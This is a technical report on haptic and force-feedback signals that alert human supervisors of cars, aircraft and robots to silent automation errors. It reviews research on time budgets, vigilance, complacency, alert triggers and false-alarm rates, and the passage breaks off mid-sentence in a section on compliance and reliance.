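# Haptic and force feedback for alerting human supervisors to automation errors

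## What the supervisor has to do, and how much time there is

Haptic feedback is information that a person receives by touch, through the skin or through the muscles and joints. Phones, game controllers, aircraft, cars and remotely operated robots all use it. This report covers its use in alerting people who watch a machine do a job and have to step in when it makes a mistake. A vibrating seat, a steering wheel that turns under the hand or a pedal that pushes back can alert them while they are looking at something else.

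A supervisor watches a system and may take it over, but is not currently controlling it. The operator is whoever is issuing the control commands, human or machine. An automation error is an action, or a failure to act, by the automation that will lead to harm unless someone corrects it. Correcting it usually means a takeover, in which the supervisor assumes control and becomes the operator. The supervisor's job differs a good deal between a car, a cockpit and a robot.

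### A driver, a pilot and a robot's overseer

In a car with partial automation (Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale shared by the standards bodies SAE and ISO), the system steers and sets the speed while the driver watches the road for anything the system does not handle. Under ISO's technical specification *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), the driver must always be ready to resume some or all of the driving, whether or not the system issues an alert. The driver may need to step in because the sensors cannot detect an object, the car has left the conditions it was designed for, or something has broken.

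Some of these systems require hands on the wheel and others let the driver take them off, but the driver has the same duty to watch and intervene in both. ISO avoids the phrase "hands-free" because drivers might conclude that their hands are free for other tasks. Drivers also keep this duty when they stop paying attention. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control keeps the speed. That person still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. The position of the hands matters a lot for haptic signals, because drivers who aren't holding the wheel can't feel it turn.

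In airline cockpits, the supervisor's role has a name. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, divides a two-person crew at all times into a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path, and a pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". According to ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, the FAA preferred "pilot monitoring" in a 2003 edition of the circular because it thought a title should describe what a pilot does.

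The circular also sets out how the monitoring pilot should step in. In the FAA's example, the monitoring pilot calls "1-dot high" when the aircraft is above the glidepath, the pilot flying answers "correcting", and the aircraft returns to the path. If the pilot flying does not respond to two successive calls, the monitoring pilot may say "I have control, going around", abandon the approach and fly the aircraft. The FAA states that the monitoring pilot must recognise the problem before doing any of this.

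When the autopilot is on, it issues the commands, so both pilots are supervisors in the sense used here. The FAA still counts the pilot flying as engaged in flying. The monitoring pilot then has to watch for errors by both the other pilot and the autopilot, and evidence about catching one kind of error does not necessarily apply to the other.

A person supervising a robot may have no cockpit. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) describes the general job as detecting faults, intervening when the automation cannot recover, and reprogramming its objectives when necessary, often while watching several automated agents at once. For example, a person might monitor a few warehouse robots on camera from another room. The video may lag, one robot can go wrong while the person is looking at another, and there is no moving wheel or stick in front of them unless a designer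 has added one.

### What the operator knows

Control engineers describe a steering task with three signals. The reference is where the vehicle should go, the command is what the operator does to the controls, and the output is where the vehicle actually goes. An operator has all three, but Gilbert and colleagues point out that a supervisor usually has only the reference and the output, and perceives both by sight.

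The operator knows the command through efference copy, an internal copy of the instruction that the brain sends to the muscles, and through proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. Together with some experience of the vehicle, these let the operator predict what should happen next and compare the prediction with what does happen. According to a theory by Von Holst and Mittelstaedt, which Gilbert and colleagues draw on, higher levels of control need to get involved only when the prediction and the outcome disagree. Drivers have this advantage over their passengers, and they rarely suffer the motion sickness that passengers do because they can anticipate the car's movements.

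A supervisor has no such prediction to check against. If a car begins to move left, a driver who turned the wheel knows the movement was intended, but a driver watching the automation has to work out from the movement whether the car is avoiding a pothole, following a bend or losing the lane.

There is also a delay before the result of a wrong command is large enough to see. Turning the steering wheel first changes the direction in which the car points, and the car's position in the lane changes only as it travels on. A command display, which continuously lets the supervisor see or feel the automation's command, is built to reveal the error during this delay. It cannot reveal a failure to act, such as not braking for an obstacle, because the command then looks and feels the same as on an ordinary stretch of road.

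A person using a command display remains a supervisor. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish this display from haptic shared control, in which the person and the automation both apply force to one control and each can sense the other's force. In shared control, the person can alter the command at any moment. A command display only conveys information from the automation to the person, who must take over to change the command.

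### Two senses of touch

A signal's modality is the sense it uses (sight, hearing or touch). The word "haptic" covers two different senses, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Receptors in the skin respond to pressure, stretching and vibration. A vibrotactile alert stimulates them with a small motor that shakes the seat, a wristband or the rim of the steering wheel to signal that something has happened. The supervisor only needs to be touching the vibrating surface, and a driver in a seat practically always is. A single buzz carries little information. Designers can add some by varying the rhythm or placing motors on the left and right, but the supervisor must first learn the code.

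Proprioception depends on receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints, which register the position and movement of a limb and the load on it. Force feedback, a force or movement that a control applies to the hand or foot, works mainly through these receptors. Such a signal always has a direction and a size. A stick might move three centimetres to the left or one centimetre to the right, and a person who has flown with that stick already knows what each movement does to the aircraft. The supervisor can feel the signal only while their hand or foot is on the control.

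In practice the two overlap. A hand resting on a moving lever feels pressure on the palm as well as movement at the wrist, and a shaking control column is a vibration alert delivered through a control. The distinction still helps to sort out what a signal could convey. A back-driven control is a stick, wheel or lever that a motor or linkage moves to match the commands of another pilot or of the automation. It gives the supervisor the proprioceptive half of the operator's knowledge, but not the efference copy, because the supervisor's brain never issued the command.

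### Failures that come without a warning

Automation can sometimes detect that it is reaching a limit and prompt the person to take over in good time. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this planned transfer with a silent failure, an automation error that occurs without warning. The system may have malfunctioned, reached a limit it was not designed to detect, or misclassified something on the road. The paper's examples include the 2016 crash in which a Tesla's automation did not identify a truck, and a lane-keeping system that loses one edge of the lane and starts to follow another marking.

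Whether a failure is silent depends partly on where the supervisor is looking. Mole and colleagues observe that a failure with a purely visual alert is effectively silent if the icon lights up outside the driver's field of view.

According to the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965), a pilot first learns of an autopilot malfunction from a deviation of the aircraft from its intended path, abnormal movement of the controls, or a reliable failure warning. A silent failure gives no warning. The supervisor also gets no cue from the controls if they do not move with the autopilot, or if nobody is touching or looking at them. The only sign left is then the vehicle's deviation from its path, which is the last of the three to appear.

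### The time budget

How much a late sign matters depends on the time budget, the time between the start of an error and the last moment at which a correction still works. For the supervisor to succeed, this inequality has to hold:

*time until the error is perceptible + time to notice it + time to decide + time to act < time to the point of no return*

The first term depends on the error and the available signals, not on how alert the supervisor is. Noticing depends on the person, and it takes longer when a complacent supervisor checks the automation less often than its real error rate warrants. Deciding covers working out what is wrong and what to do about it, and acting covers getting hands or feet to the controls and making the first effective movement. A haptic signal can shorten any of these, or lengthen one while shortening another. For example, a buzz can make a driver notice a problem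 sooner, but some of the time saved is lost if the driver then has to work out what the buzz meant before deciding what to do.

Published figures are often measured from a different starting point. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on conditional automation (Level 3), where the driver may watch a video until the system requests a takeover. Its time budget begins at that request. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input on the steering wheel or brake, and treats that time as the lower limit of a sufficient budget. This is sensible for a system that requests takeovers, but it leaves out the time before a person or the system detects the error, and in a silent failure there is no request to measure from.

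The 1965 FAA circular measures the delay from an even later point, when the pilot has recognised the malfunction. To show that an autopilot was acceptable, a test pilot waited three seconds after that point before correcting a simulated malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, or one second in turns and on approach. The aircraft had to stay within safe loads and free of dangerous deviations. The current US rule, as reproduced in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, assumes that the pilot begins to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time".

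For silent failures in lane keeping, Mole and colleagues measure the available time from the moment of the error. Time-to-lane-crossing at the failure is how long the car would take to reach the lane boundary if the driver did nothing. Subtracting the driver's reaction time gives the time-to-lane-crossing at takeover, the time left when the driver takes control.

### A worked example

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is travelling in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, with 0.9 m to spare on each side. The automation makes a steering error, and the car starts to drift sideways with a constant acceleration of 0.5 m/s². These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

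An object starting from rest with constant acceleration *a* covers a distance *d* in a time *t* = √(2*d*/*a*). The car therefore reaches the lane line after √(2 × 0.9 / 0.5), or about 1.9 s. Suppose the driver, who is looking at the road, can first see the drift when it reaches 0.3 m. That takes √(2 × 0.3 / 0.5), or about 1.1 s, and leaves 0.8 s for noticing, deciding and acting. A cue that the driver could feel 0.3 s after the error began would double that time to 1.6 s.

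When the drift becomes visible, the car has covered only a third of the distance to the line, but 58% of the time has gone, because the drift starts slowly and accelerates. That percentage is the same however sharp the error is. With twice the acceleration, the car reaches the line in 1.3 s, and the driver still cannot see the drift for the first 58% of that time. Even in the slower case, the driver has only 0.8 s left once the drift is visible, which is less than the one second that the 1965 circular allowed a pilot on approach *after* recognising the fault.

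The sum flatters the driver, since it ignores the distance needed to stop the drift. When the drift becomes visible the car is already moving sideways at about 0.55 m/s, and it goes on moving towards the line while the driver steers against it. The real point of no return therefore comes before the line, and how long before depends on how hard the driver corrects:

| First sign of the error | Time left until the line | Time left if the correction slows the drift at 2 m/s² | Time left if it slows the drift at 0.5 m/s² |
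|---|---|---|---|
| Drift seen at 0.3 m | 0.8 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s |
| Cue felt at 0.3 s | 1.6 s | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |

With a gentle correction, the driver who relies on sight has almost no time left, while the driver who felt the cue still has about a second. The early cue gives the driver an extra 0.8 s in every column, but this matters more when less time remains.

The example assumes that a cue can arrive at 0.3 s, which different haptic signals would have to achieve in different ways. A device must detect the error before it can trigger a vibration alert. Controls that move with the automation need no detector, because the supervisor feels the wrong command as the automation issues it, but the supervisor must then recognise it as wrong. Forces that resist or push act on the hand or foot that will make the correction, and can hold it back from a wrong movement or start it on the right one.

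## Why people watching automation miss its errors

Some supervisors are slow to notice an error, and others never notice it. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people watch three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors in that time. It missed something it should have reported, which 34% of participants caught, and it raised a false alarm, which 67% caught.

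Researchers give three explanations for results like these. The vigilance decrement is a decline in a person's ability to detect rare events as a watch goes on. Complacency is checking the automation too seldom, usually because the person is attending to something else. A person who is out of the loop has lost track of what the system is doing, and may look straight at it without seeing that anything is wrong. A tired driver can have all three problems at once, but the remedies differ. A break may restore vigilance, but it doesn't help a driver who feels fresh and trusts the car to manage while they read a message.

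### The decline of attention over time

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching, and the skills they need for taking over fade without practice. According to vigilance research she cited, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, similarly states that the old vigilance problems return when instruments that detect targets for people malfunction.

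Not everyone accepts that the decrement matters outside the laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, reports Hancock's objection that experimenters create the decrement by imposing an artificial watch on people. In response, it reports that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, as do people doing surveillance and military monitoring. This shows that the decrement occurs in realistic tasks, but it doesn't entirely answer Hancock, because a driver who has to watch a car steer itself is also keeping a watch imposed by the car's designer.

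Long sessions tire people and also give them little to do, so most experiments cannot tell a loss of vigilance from disengagement. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the two separately, using long waits between events to produce disengagement and a long session to reduce vigilance. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes while the autopilot made 154 significant changes to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, 8 to 92 seconds apart. Under an artificial rule, the volunteers judged each change correct if it went in the same direction as the previous one and incorrect otherwise.

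Participants responded more slowly after long waits. They looked around the display less both after long waits and late in the session, but other eye measures, such as blinks and eyelid opening, differed between the two states. The sample was small, and the task was quite different from flying. Still, a change came every 35 seconds on average and the longest wait was about a minute and a half, so people may begin to disengage during pauses much shorter than those on an ordinary motorway drive.

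### Reliable automation and competing tasks

The best-known experiments on complacency gave people other tasks besides monitoring the automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the gauges for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed.

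*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a similar experiment with 24 adults, using four gauges and 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. When the automation caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed one, the failure was silent. The green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

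For half the participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 out of 16 (87.5%) or 9 out of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, its reliability alternated between those two rates every ten minutes, so average reliability was the same in both conditions. The group with variable reliability soon caught more than 80% of the automation's misses, while the group with constant reliability caught significantly fewer in every block after the first. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up.

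The 1993 experiments are also the best reason to distinguish complacency from the vigilance decrement. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected the automation's failures very efficiently, regardless of its reliability. If time alone had caused the misses, these participants should have missed failures too.

In other work by the same group, participants did tracking and fuel tasks by hand. They caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they also monitored the engine themselves, and under 40% when automation monitored it, according to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the US research organisation MITRE. The review also reports that pilots caught less than 60%.

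Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency by how people divide their attention. When manual and automated tasks compete, people favour the manual ones, which can be reasonable if the automation is reliable. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not prevent it. Eye-movement studies support this explanation. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the automated task's part of the screen. Two teams tried to solve the problem by moving that task to the centre of the screen, but neither succeeded.

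### When a missed error is complacency

Even a supervisor with a sensible routine will miss some errors, so a missed error does not prove complacency. Merritt and colleagues describe inferring complacency from missed errors as somewhat circular, because complacency is then defined partly by the outcome it is supposed to explain.

Suppose the supervisor looks at the automation every *T* seconds, each look reveals any error present, and an error can be corrected only within *B* seconds of starting. If *T* is longer than *B*, the supervisor catches a fraction *B*/*T* of the errors. In the 1992 experiment *B* was ten seconds, so a participant who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught only half of the automation's misses, even with no lapse of concentration.

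Whether that participant should have looked more often depends on the costs. Let each look cost *c* in lost performance on the other tasks, let each missed error cost *L*, and let errors begin at an average rate of λ per second. For any *T* of at least *B*, the cost per second is:

*c*/*T* + λ*L*(1 − *B*/*T*)

If λ*LB* is greater than *c*, this cost falls as *T* gets shorter, until *T* equals *B*. If λ*LB* is less than *c*, the cost keeps falling as *T* gets longer. The best policy in this simple model is therefore to look every *B* seconds or not at all.

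Participants faced two automation errors in 600 seconds when reliability was constant at 87.5%, and seven when it was constant at 56.25%. Looking every ten seconds was worthwhile for the first group if missing an error was more than 30 times as bad as having to look once, and for the second group if it was more than about nine times as bad. If it was more than 30 times as bad, both groups should have checked at the same rate, although the second faced three and a half times as many errors.

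Bagheri and Jamieson reached a similar result in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Using a model built for a multi-task flight simulation, they found that the best sampling strategy should be the same whatever the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently but improved as they gained experience with it. They conclude from this improvement that complacency does not explain the poor monitoring.

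One reply is to accept the objection and measure complacency against an optimal rate of looking, as the definition used here requires. The 1992 experiment also provides evidence against the objection. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught many more errors than the others, with the same average number of errors and the same instructions, yet did no worse at tracking or fuel management. The others therefore gained nothing measurable on their manual tasks by neglecting the gauges, so their neglect is hard to explain as a sensible trade-off. However, they may have neglected the gauges partly because the researchers had told everyone to focus on the manual tasks.

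The evidence is mixed on whether people watch automation less as it becomes more reliable. The 1992 experiment found no significant difference between constant reliability of 56.25% and 87.5%. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants simultaneously watched displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention about equally between the displays, and detection hardly varied with reliability. Detection was worse when the workload was high, and participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. However, Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which highly reliable systems made complacency more likely. The effect of competing work is better established than the effect of reliability.

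Researchers have also used questionnaires to measure people's tendency towards complacency, with mixed results. MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Those with high complacency scores were worse at monitoring, but they were also worse at tracking, so a shift of attention to the manual task does not fully explain their poor monitoring. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and 0.71 with everyday lapses of attention, so the scale may partly measure general inattentiveness.

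Merritt and colleagues wrote new survey items about monitoring automation under a heavy workload and tested them on 475 people online. Answers to these items predicted how often respondents said they would check automation in imagined situations (a correlation of −0.42 with complacency), but the researchers did not observe anyone monitoring a real system.

### Losing track of what the system is doing

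A supervisor who is awake and looks often enough can still be out of the loop. Ficarella and colleagues describe this problem as difficulty predicting what the automation will do and processing new information. They count disengagement and declining vigilance among the contributors, but being out of the loop is a separate problem. When the automation fails, the supervisor may struggle to identify the cause and choose a response.

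A driver's eyes normally guide the hands, and automatic steering breaks this link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead more often than drivers who steered for themselves. But after taking over, they drove less stably, with larger sideways deviations and less time left before a collision. They had been looking at the road, so ordinary inattention is a poor explanation.

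Kessel and Wickens tested whether controlling a system helps people notice its faults. As Gawron recounts, participants in their 1978 experiments either tracked a moving target in two dimensions with a joystick or watched automation track it. The system's response to commands changed abruptly during the task, and participants pulled a trigger when they noticed. Those in manual control noticed sooner and more accurately. This is indirect evidence about the errors that concern a supervisor, because the fault was in the system's response and not in the automation's commands.

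Kessel and Wickens attributed the advantage to proprioception. To test this, they compared a joystick that had 520 grams of resistance with one that had none, and were surprised to find that removing the resistance did not impair detection. This result counts against resistance as the important cue, but it does not rule out proprioception, because a person using a free-moving stick can still feel where their hand is and still knows what command they gave.

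A later experiment by Wickens and Kessel supports the idea that controllers and monitors rely on different information. Mental arithmetic impaired detection by people watching the automation, but a second tracking task did not. For people in manual control, the second tracking task was what impaired detection. Wickens and Kessel concluded that monitors used vision and central mental processing, while controllers used proprioception.

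Ephrath and Curry found the opposite when 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility. The pilots were slower to detect failures in whichever axis they were flying by hand, and the only failures they missed were in that axis. Rouse's explanation, also in Gawron's review, is that control helps when it provides useful cues and leaves the person enough capacity to use them, and otherwise only adds work. This fits the different results from a simple tracking task and a blind landing, although neither experiment tested it directly. It also suggests why a designer might want to give supervisors some of an operator's bodily cues without the operator's workload.

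### Obvious failures and quiet ones

How quickly people notice an error also depends on the error. Gai and Curry (1977) had two pilots monitor fully automated approaches and landings in a simulator, with errors introduced into the glide slope or airspeed indicator. The pilots detected large errors faster than small ones and tended to notice glide slope errors sooner than airspeed errors.

Vreuls and colleagues (1968) compared kinds of autopilot failure on final approach. In a passive failure, the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft. In a "soft over" failure, it introduced a drift of 0.25 degrees per second. Pilots missed 39 of the 216 passive failures (18%) but only 5 of the 216 soft-over failures (2%). A caution light reduced misses. Pilots who did respond sometimes misidentified the axis that had failed or disengaged the wrong one.

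Gawron gives these times for Vreuls and colleagues and for two later simulator studies by Beringer:

| Failure | Pilots | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot stops controlling, no caution light (Vreuls and colleagues) | Not given | 15.7 s on average to detect |
| Drift of 0.25 degrees per second, no caution light (Vreuls and colleagues) | Not given | 7.2 s on average to detect |
| Slow pitch change of 0.2 degrees per second (Beringer, 1996) | 29 | 21.2 to 85.1 s to respond |
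| Roll of 6 degrees per second (Beringer, 1996) | 29 | 11.8 to 53.8 s to respond |
| Slow pitch change of 0.2 degrees per second (Beringer and Harris, 1997) | 24 | 0.33 to 73.7 s to recognise or respond |
| Slowly drifting attitude indicator (Beringer and Harris, 1997) | 24 | 12.7 to 263 s to recognise or respond |
| Runaway roll of 12 to 15 degrees per second (Beringer and Harris, 1997) | 24 | 1.1 to 4.9 s to recognise or respond |

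The rows are not strictly comparable, since a response time includes deciding and acting as well as noticing. The fastest reaction to the slow pitch change came after 0.33 seconds, when the aircraft had pitched by less than a tenth of a degree, so that pilot may well have been reacting to something else. Even so, the longest time was under five seconds for a runaway roll and over four minutes for a drifting attitude indicator.

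### What a signal has to overcome

An alerting signal therefore has to reach a person whose eyes and attention are on something else. The failed attempts to prevent complacency with a central display suggest that putting the information in plain view isn't enough. The signal also has to work after a long period in which nothing went wrong. If the person has lost track of the system, a signal that conveys what the automation is doing will be more useful than one that only draws their attention.

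None of the experiments described so far tested whether touch signals can alert people to automation errors. People might stop attending to a lever that moves under the hand, just as they stop looking at a reliable gauge. Passive failures would also be hard to feel, because a control that moves with the autopilot's commands would stop moving.

Supervisors who miss a silent failure that does no immediate harm may also come to trust the automation more. In the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, trust fell among participants who detected the automation's failures and rose among those who did not. A signal that reveals such failures could correct this misplaced trust as well as prevent accidents.

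An obvious failure may not keep people watchful for long. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied 40 drivers in a simulator with Level 3 automation, who could watch YouTube but remained responsible for safety. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers monitored more as soon as the failure started, but the extra monitoring stopped as soon as the failure ended, though the researchers had expected it to fade slowly. Trust later recovered fully.

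### Why experiments make people look better at this than they are

Only the first failure in an experiment can really surprise a participant. After that, the participant knows that the automation fails, what a failure looks like and probably what the experimenter is interested in. In ordinary use, a supervisor may go months without seeing an error. In the study by Ebinger and colleagues, participants quickly returned to normal monitoring after a failure, which suggests that a past failure does not always keep people on guard. But a participant who expects more failures during the session has a good reason to keep checking.

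The automation in complacency experiments is often much less reliable than a commercial product would be. Even the 87.5% reliable system in the 1992 experiment made 12 errors an hour. Participants whose automation had constant reliability still missed many of them, so a person watching for an error that comes once a year might well do worse. In the model above, suppose a car makes one dangerous steering error in 100 hours and the driver has two seconds to correct it. Looking every two seconds is worth it only if missing an error is more than 180,000 times as bad as having to look once. A serious crash may well be that bad, but drivers can hardly learn this from experience, because they find nothing wrong almost every time they look.

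Some recent driving studies go further and warn participants in advance that the automation may fail. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation failed silently in every automated trial, steering the car towards a possible side collision with a motorcycle. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and "may falsely detect objects, potentially leading to collisions". This warning was reasonable for a study of how drivers exercise control when the automation fails, but the results provide little evidence of how many unprepared drivers would notice the failure in time.

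Distraction further widens the gap between laboratory results and real driving. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on interfaces for silent failures in Level 2 cars, cites earlier work in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and left their lane more often. An experiment that asks people only to watch the road leaves out one of the main reasons they miss errors.

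Experimenters use many failures because a participant who experiences only one surprise provides only one observation. The 34% detection rate for the missed report in *Near-Perfect Automation* comes from 73 observations, so its 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Comparing two signals is harder. If 10 of 20 drivers noticed a first failure with one signal and 15 of 20 noticed it with another, the difference of 25 percentage points would not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

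## What sets off a signal, and which errors set off none

A haptic signal can be a triggered alert or a continuous display. A triggered alert, such as a buzz in the seat, stays off until a detector finds something wrong. A continuous display, such as a steering wheel that turns with the automation's commands, runs all the time.

An alert can reach a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. But if the detector misses an error, the alert stays off, and the supervisor may assume that all is well. A continuous display can reveal errors that the detector misses, but it is just as active during the long periods when the automation is right.

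### Four classes of error

The automation can detect some of its own failures. For example, if dirt covers a camera, the software can detect that the picture has gone dark and set off an alert.

An independent monitor can detect other failures that the automation misses. Suppose a steering motor sticks, so that the road wheels turn less than the software commanded. The command is correct, so a display of it would look normal, but a separate sensor on the road wheels can detect the mismatch.

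Sometimes the automation issues a wrong command and nothing on board detects the failure. For example, a lane-keeping system that follows the wrong marking will steer smoothly towards the wrong place. No alert goes off, because every component is working normally but with incorrect information about the road. A supervisor with a hand on the wheel can still feel it start to turn.

The automation may also fail to act when needed, as when it does not brake for a pedestrian it has not detected. A command display cannot reveal this error, but a display of what the automation has detected can help. If that display marks every pedestrian except the one ahead, a supervisor who has seen that pedestrian can tell that the automation failed to detect them.

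| Error | Triggered alert | Display of the automation's command | Display of what the automation has detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation detects its own failure | Reveals it | Reveals it only if the command changes | Reveals it only if it affects detection |
| An independent monitor detects the failure | Reveals it | Reveals it only if the command is wrong | Reveals it only if it affects detection |
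| Confident wrong command that nothing detects | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if the supervisor recognises the command as wrong | Reveals it if a visible detection mistake caused it |
| Failure to act that nothing detects | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if the automation missed an object that the supervisor has seen |

Whether an error sets off a signal depends on the equipment as well as the error, since a second sensor can detect a failure that the first misses. But if the second sensor is reliable enough, the designer can connect it to the automation, which can then avoid the error without the supervisor. The errors left for a person therefore tend to be those that no device detects well. A sensor that is too unreliable to control the brakes can still be useful for alerts, because a false buzz does less harm than a false emergency stop.

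### How a trigger works

A trigger compares a measurement with a limit and turns on the alert when the measurement crosses it. Designers often make the trigger wait until the measurement has stayed over the limit for a moment, so that brief sensor noise does not set it off. This wait leaves the supervisor less time to respond.

In self-diagnosis, the automation measures its own condition, such as the quality of a camera image, the agreement between two sensors or the software's confidence in a classification. This method can miss errors because the faulty system is checking itself. For example, if the software classifies a truck as empty road with high confidence, a confidence check does not detect the error.

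An independent monitor can use a model of the vehicle to predict how the vehicle should respond to the automation's command. It sets off an alert if the measured response differs too much from the prediction. This detects a sticking steering motor, but not a wrong command that the car carries out perfectly. To detect a wrong command, the monitor needs a separate sensor observing the road, and that sensor must not fail in the same conditions as the automation's, as when two cameras facing a low sun both miss the same truck.

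A trigger can also be based on an error's predicted consequence, whatever the cause. A simple lane-departure trigger estimates the time to lane crossing by dividing the distance to the line by the car's current sideways speed. It sets off an alert when that time falls below a threshold.

The table compares three thresholds for the drifting car in the earlier example, which reaches the line after 1.9 s. The last column gives the sideways speed at which a car in the middle of the lane would set off the alert, even if its driver was about to correct the drift.

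| Alert when predicted time to crossing falls below | Alert comes after | Time left until the line | Sideways speed that sets it off in mid-lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.1 s | 0.8 s | 0.90 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.8 s | 1.1 s | 0.45 m/s |
| 4 s | 0.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.23 m/s |

The one-second threshold leaves less than a second because the calculation assumes a steady drift, but this drift is accelerating. Its alert comes no sooner than the driver in the example could have seen the movement, so it helps only a driver who is looking elsewhere. The four-second threshold roughly doubles the time left, but much gentler movements also set it off. None of the three helps if the trigger uses the same camera that has locked on to the wrong marking, because it then calculates the time to the wrong line.

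The same trade-off affects collision warnings. Jones explains in the master's thesis *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding a hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary. The sensor may have detected a hazard that isn't there, or a real hazard may have gone away by itself.

Finally, a trigger can respond to the supervisor's own state. An eye-tracking camera could set off an alert whenever a driver looks away for too long, even without evidence that the automation has failed. Such an alert could help with all four classes of error because it gets the person to look, but they would still have to find the error themselves, and most of these alerts would come when nothing was wrong.

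Juárez, Hernández-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation*, tested a system with 25 pairs, each a pilot and a telemetry engineer. The system used a 14-channel EEG headset and eye tracking to classify the pilot's state as channelised attention, diverted attention or surprise. A learned controller then adjusted haptic cues to the pilot, while a traffic-light display showed the engineer whether to speak on the radio or wait.

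Pilots reacted faster to urgent warnings with the system than without it, and communication breakdowns fell by more than 30%. But the pilots were controlling the vehicle, not supervising automation, and both the haptic cues and the timing of radio messages differed between the two conditions. Juárez and colleagues present the results as evidence of feasibility in a simulator.

### Why most alerts can be false

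A detector's hit rate is the share of errors that set off an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of error-free intervals that do. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both rates. But the supervisor needs to know how likely an alert is to be true, which also depends on how often errors occur.

Suppose the automation makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 monitoring intervals, and the detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 intervals, the detector catches 95 of the 100 errors and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 intervals. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, are true.

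In general, if *p* is the probability of an error in an interval, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is:

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A better hit rate hardly changes the share of alerts that are true. Even if the detector caught every error, that share would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To raise it to half, the designer has to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, a tenth of its original value. With ten-second intervals, false alarms would then come just under three hours apart on average, instead of about every 17 minutes.

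As automation makes fewer errors, a larger share of the alerts are false. If errors occur in only 1 of 100,000 intervals, or about once in 280 hours, less than 1% of the alerts from even the improved detector are true. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this base-rate argument about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, and later data from ordinary driving support it.

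Designers usually prefer a false alarm to a missed accident. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a fail-safe approach, in which very low thresholds let the slightest deviation set off an alarm. This approach makes sense if false alarms are only a brief annoyance, but less so if they also change how people respond to true alarms.

### How people respond to unreliable alerts

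Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance with an alert system, the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, from reliance on it, the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no help. In the others, a synthesised voice announced failures. After practice, each student completed 80 half-minute trials, half of which included a failure.

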